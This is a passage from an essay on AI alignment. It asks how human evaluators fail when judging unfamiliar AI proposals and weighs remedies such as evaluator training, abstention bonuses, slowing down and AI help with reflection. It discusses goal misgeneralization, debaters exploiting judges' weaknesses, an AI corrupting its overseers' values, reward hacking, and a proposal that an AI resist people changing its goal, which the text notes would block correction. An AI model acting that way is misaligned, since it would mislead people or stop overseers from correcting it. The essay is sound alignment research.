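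Missing information now accounts for 14 points instead of 6. Selection accounts for 16 points when people lack information and 8 when they have it. The two changes add up to 22 points in either order, but 8 of those points arise only when people both lack information and choose from many drafts, because selection then favors drafts with flaws they can't see.

For a city deciding what to do, comparing each remedy with its current system is more useful than averaging the two orders, which gives 10 points for information and 12 for selection. The current failure rate is 41%. Full information would lower it by 14 points and using a single draft would lower it by 16, but doing both would lower it by 22, not 30. Using a single draft also gives up the better designs that selection finds, so the lower failure rate might not be worth it.

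Measuring every combination would take 16 conditions, since there are two levels of familiarity, two levels of information and four ways to pick a draft. A developer who can't run all of them could start from the deployed system and reverse one factor at a time.

### What the test can't detect

A policy that has learned the wrong goal, such as the one that cuts chlorine during a cholera outbreak, might not raise any figure in these tables, because a badly scored action doesn't count as approved. To detect it, the researcher would have to let the policy act in new situations and score its actions afterwards. Low scores from everyone, together with obvious skill at cutting chlorine, would suggest goal misgeneralization. To rule out inability, she could ask the policy for a plan to protect the water and see whether it can write one.

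The test also needs someone who knows which designs are bad. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses the same difficulty for debate. People want to use debate on questions where they have no other source of truth, since otherwise they could train models on that source directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether debate gave the right answer. The paper suggests starting in simple domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't.

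How much those results show about harder questions depends on whether skill at judging carries over between domains. Irving and Askell consider this transfer necessary for trusting debate. They cite evidence that expertise often doesn't carry over, but think the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it doesn't, an experiment with invented machines would reveal little about a computer game that has evolved its own inhabitants.

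Sometimes people know part of the answer. In a study that Irving and Askell describe, researchers replied to job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned names, and the name affected the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a response, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. A researcher could test whether debate reduces the effect, and could run a similar test for the evolved creatures by changing a detail that everyone agrees is irrelevant. This test would expose some errors, but people could pass it and still be wrong about the creatures.

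### Training and choosing evaluators

If human-side shift is a large part of the problem, the obvious remedy is to give the evaluators experience with a wider range of cases. The city could buy the records of films that other cities have run and have its engineers judge the original proposals before seeing the outcomes. The engineers could get years' worth of feedback in a few weeks, as long as the other cities' films resemble their own.

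The city could also look for people who already judge well. Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model is Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. These superforecasters stayed accurate for years, improved with careful practice and did better in teams. A short course in probability also improved forecasters' accuracy, and the benefit was still there one to two years later.

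A later tournament suggests a limit to selecting people by their record. In 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular risks, made predictions about long-term threats to humanity. The questions settled since then include some on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. A good general record therefore roughly made up for a lack of specialist knowledge, which is useful when there are no specialists, but it gave no overall advantage over that knowledge. The result also doesn't show how well either group would do on questions less like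 those they had seen before.

There is less reason to expect training to help with moral questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found no level of expertise at which order effects were detectably smaller. They also tested whether time to think would make philosophers' verdicts more stable, by imposing a delay and encouraging people to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Later studies have confirmed the findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous.

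Rohin Shah hoped that developers could train the people who supervise an AI not to have these problems, since that would make the technical side of alignment look a lot easier. He imagined that each AI would have highly trained supervisors and would learn from them to consider whether people are ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai doubted that training could reliably prevent the corruption that comes with so much power, and pointed out that the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training.

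The forecasting results give Shah's hope some support for factual questions, where supervisors can learn from outcomes. But whether people are ready for a technology is partly a question of value, and the studies of philosophers are discouraging about such questions. Shah also suggested leaving the remaining problems to the future, which works only if early mistakes stay reversible. Dai thought that if people's values were corrupted before developers had a safer design, the damage probably wouldn't be undone.

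### Letting evaluators decline to answer

An evaluator who recognizes that a question is outside her range could decline to rate it, or pass it to someone else. *Double or Nothing*, a 2014 study of paid online workers, designed a bonus that makes this worthwhile. The employer hides some questions with known answers among the rest. Each right answer to one of these multiplies the worker's bonus by $1/T$, where $T$ is the confidence the employer wants, and a wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero. Skipping leaves it unchanged. A worker whose chance of being right is $p$ should therefore answer only if

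$$p \times \frac{1}{T} > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p > T$$

If $T$ is 0.75, a right answer multiplies the bonus by 1.33. On average, answering then multiplies it by 1.07 for someone who is 80% sure, but by 0.93 for someone who is 70% sure.

*Double or Nothing* (2014) tested this on nine tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers who were paid a fixed sum for each right answer. Skipping leaves fewer answers to combine, but majority votes on the five multiple-choice tasks were still usually more accurate with it, and in many comparisons they had half as many errors or fewer. The employer paid about the same or less. The study calls these experiments preliminary because workers saw the scheme only briefly and couldn't have understood it completely.

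The scheme assumes that people know how sure they should be. In some of the study's simulations, workers misjudged their own accuracy, but they were about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. People judging cases outside their range may be overconfident much more often. An engineer who feels 90% sure about every film, but is right about only half of them, will keep answering. Repeatedly losing her bonus might teach her to skip films, but only if the city has films with known outcomes to use as hidden test questions.

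Getting people to abstain honestly also costs money. *Double or Nothing* proves that if an employer always pays the minimum to people who give no right answers, someone who is unsure of everything has no reason to skip every question. The employer therefore has to pay people for saying they don't know. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that this leaves less money for labels.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether developers could use confidence in less drastic ways, for example by giving less weight to ratings an evaluator is unsure of, or to evaluators whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. It also asks whether it helps to let evaluators discuss a case before rating it, and whether giving them more time per rating is worth getting fewer ratings. These are open questions. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone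 could in theory know.

If the engineers skip a film, the city can send it to someone who has run films. If nobody has, it can delay the decision. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually available as a safe fallback for long-term safety, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. An AI that recognizes a disagreement among people could likewise return the question to them or choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right. Dai's game is a harder case because leaving it running is also a choice, and could be harmful.

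### Slowing down

Gradual change limits how many decisions people make before they see the results of earlier ones. If the city approved one film a year instead of one a month, it would approve two films, rather than two dozen, before it learned how the first turned out. The engineers would also have a chance to learn from each film before judging the next.

This works if the results are visible and arrive soon enough. It would not have helped the people in the earlier thought experiment whose atmosphere drove them mad too slowly for anyone to notice. Waiting may also put a city at a disadvantage, for example if a rival builds good films sooner.

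People could postpone choices that nobody can reverse. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai considered a scenario in which everyone agrees to stop technological progress after advanced AI arrives but before colonizing space. People then spend thousands or millions of years on the hard philosophical questions, perhaps with AI's help. He thought they would probably need at least a hundred years. He also thought it quite possible that solving the questions well enough for a pretty good future isn't that hard, but he didn't want to rely on that. The plan requires agreement on a scale that people have never achieved, and it would take longer than any other remedy in this section.

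Shah was most optimistic about a scenario without a general halt, in which AI systems help their users and keep them safe while people gradually work out the philosophy. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their own values drifting. If these overseers were also risk-averse enough, a helpful AI would take care not to corrupt them.

Dai answered that people can want to avoid risks without knowing how, and returned to his worry that an AI's questions could corrupt its overseer. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back such questions until it had helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted. This seems reasonable if the questions can wait and the AI can recognize the dangerous ones before it has the theory.

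### People kept in familiar surroundings

Dai also had a more technical idea, in which an accurate simulation of a human brain could live with other simulated people in a safe and familiar virtual environment. These idealized people wouldn't have to deal with strange situations before they were ready, and no outside agent could manipulate them. An AI could then aim to do what a group of them would want after long reflection.

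Running such a simulation would take too much computing power, so Dai proposed that the AI start by learning from actual people as a way to find out what the idealized people would want. If the actual people later became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work this out directly.

Shah objected that he would often trust people in a situation more than people reasoning about it from a distance. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who defended waterboarding until he underwent it. Christiano replied that the idealized people could choose to have any experiences they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted this. The protected environment was meant to let them choose when to have those experiences.

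The plan still depends on predicting people who don't exist. Another commenter noted that the idealized people might be inaccurate copies who make worse decisions than real ones. The idealized people's situation would also be unlike anything in the AI's training data, which could cause model distribution shift. Dai wanted the AI to resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal, in case they had become corrupted without the AI noticing. If the AI had misjudged what the idealized people want, that resistance would also prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

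### Help with reflection

For an AI's users, whom nobody can replace with better-trained people, Christiano listed these measures:

- learn more about how to deliberate well and what corrupts people's values;
- build AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want;
- change institutions and surroundings, for example by having the makers of potentially manipulative products set safer defaults;
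- give very wise people more influence.

Safer defaults are the most practical of these, because a company can change a default without settling any philosophical question. Giving wise people more influence requires identifying them, which is as hard as finding a superjudge when the questions have no known answers. Work on deliberation and clarifying values is closest to what Dai wants, and some researchers are now trying to train AI to help with it.

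*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes one such attempt. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to predict how experts had rated critiques of arguments on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. On critiques it hadn't seen, training closed about half the gap between Qwen and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorized particular phrases.

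In one test set, the experts considered 100 critiques nearly worthless. Before training, the model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the AI-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Someone who asked the untrained model for the best objections to their view could easily have received fluent nonsense. The gap between the AI-written and human-written critiques may be partly due to selection, because the researchers had used judge models to filter the AI-written ones, and the bad ones that remained were those that judge models tend to overrate.

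The trained model applies the experts' judgement more widely, but it has learned to agree with them, and most of these questions have no answer key. If the experts are judging questions outside the range where they are reliable, the model will tend to repeat their mistakes. The researchers next want to train other models to score well when this model judges them, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge.

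Dai and Shah also disagree about whether AI will improve at philosophy as fast as at technology. In Forethought's podcast interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science. Elsewhere he has argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, so it would be suspicious if the same methods suited both. He also expects developers to invest more in technical skill because customers will pay more for it. Shah suggested that the gap might narrow, because people are only just capable of philosophy and AI may have more room to improve there, but he warned that this intuition was fragile and probably wrong.

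### Matching remedies to problems

The table combines these measures with the remedies from earlier sections. Most entries are based on the arguments about each method, and only a few on experiments.

| Remedy | Human-side shift | Goodhart effect | Model distribution shift | Latent-knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less selection for high scores | Helps if selection favours unfamiliar proposals | Helps | Helps by keeping outputs ordinary | Makes it less costly |
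| New ratings on unfamiliar questions | Teaches it to the reward model | Helps with the reward model's errors | Helps | Teaches its effects to the reward model |
| Ratings on familiar questions only | Keeps it out of the ratings | Worse if the reward model extrapolates badly | Worse | May help if the model uses what it knows |
| Eliciting the model's knowledge | Worse if the concepts are unfamiliar | Helps by exposing hidden flaws | No direct effect | Helps |
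| Debate and splitting questions up | Helps if the pieces are familiar | Worse if debaters seek out people's weak spots | No direct effect | Helps |
| Training and choosing evaluators | Helps where outcomes are known | Helps by making errors smaller | No effect until they give new ratings | No effect |
| Letting evaluators decline | Helps if they know their limits | Worse if selection favours confident mistakes | Worse, because fewer unfamiliar cases have ratings | No effect if they don't know a fact is missing |
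| Gradual change and postponement | Helps if feedback arrives | Helps if failures become visible | Helps by leaving time to retrain | Helps if the facts come out |
| Consulting idealized people | Helps in principle | No direct effect | Worse | No effect |
| AI help with reflection | May help | Worse if the AI learns to win approval | Worse beyond the experts' questions | May help |

New ratings on unfamiliar questions also teach the reward model the evaluators' mistakes, as they did with the films. In the invented experiment, the evaluators' own choices among 64 drafts are bad 41% of the time, and retraining lowers the reward model's rate of bad choices from 50% to 42%. The model couldn't be expected to do much better, because it is learning to predict the same evaluators' judgments. If its choices had been bad only 30% of the time before retraining, the same retraining would have raised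 that rate by about 12 points.

Elicitation can turn a latent-knowledge gap into human-side shift. Suppose the AI expects a film to fail because the balance between groups of microbes has changed in a way no textbook describes, and it reports this fully and truthfully. The engineers now have the fact but don't know what it means for the water, so the 6 points that came from missing information could remain as an error of competence. The AI could instead tell them that the water will become unsafe in January, but they would have to take that on trust. Teaching them the new concept with examples of failed films would amount to training them.

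Rating only familiar questions has the opposite trade-off. It keeps the evaluators' mistakes out of the reward model but relies on how the model extrapolates. In the invented experiment, the reward model that picks bad designs 50% of the time learned only from ratings of the familiar machine, so its mistakes on the unfamiliar machine come from its own extrapolation. The 15 points of human-side shift describe what people would get wrong if they judged the unfamiliar designs themselves. Even then, people would pick bad designs 9 points less often than the model.
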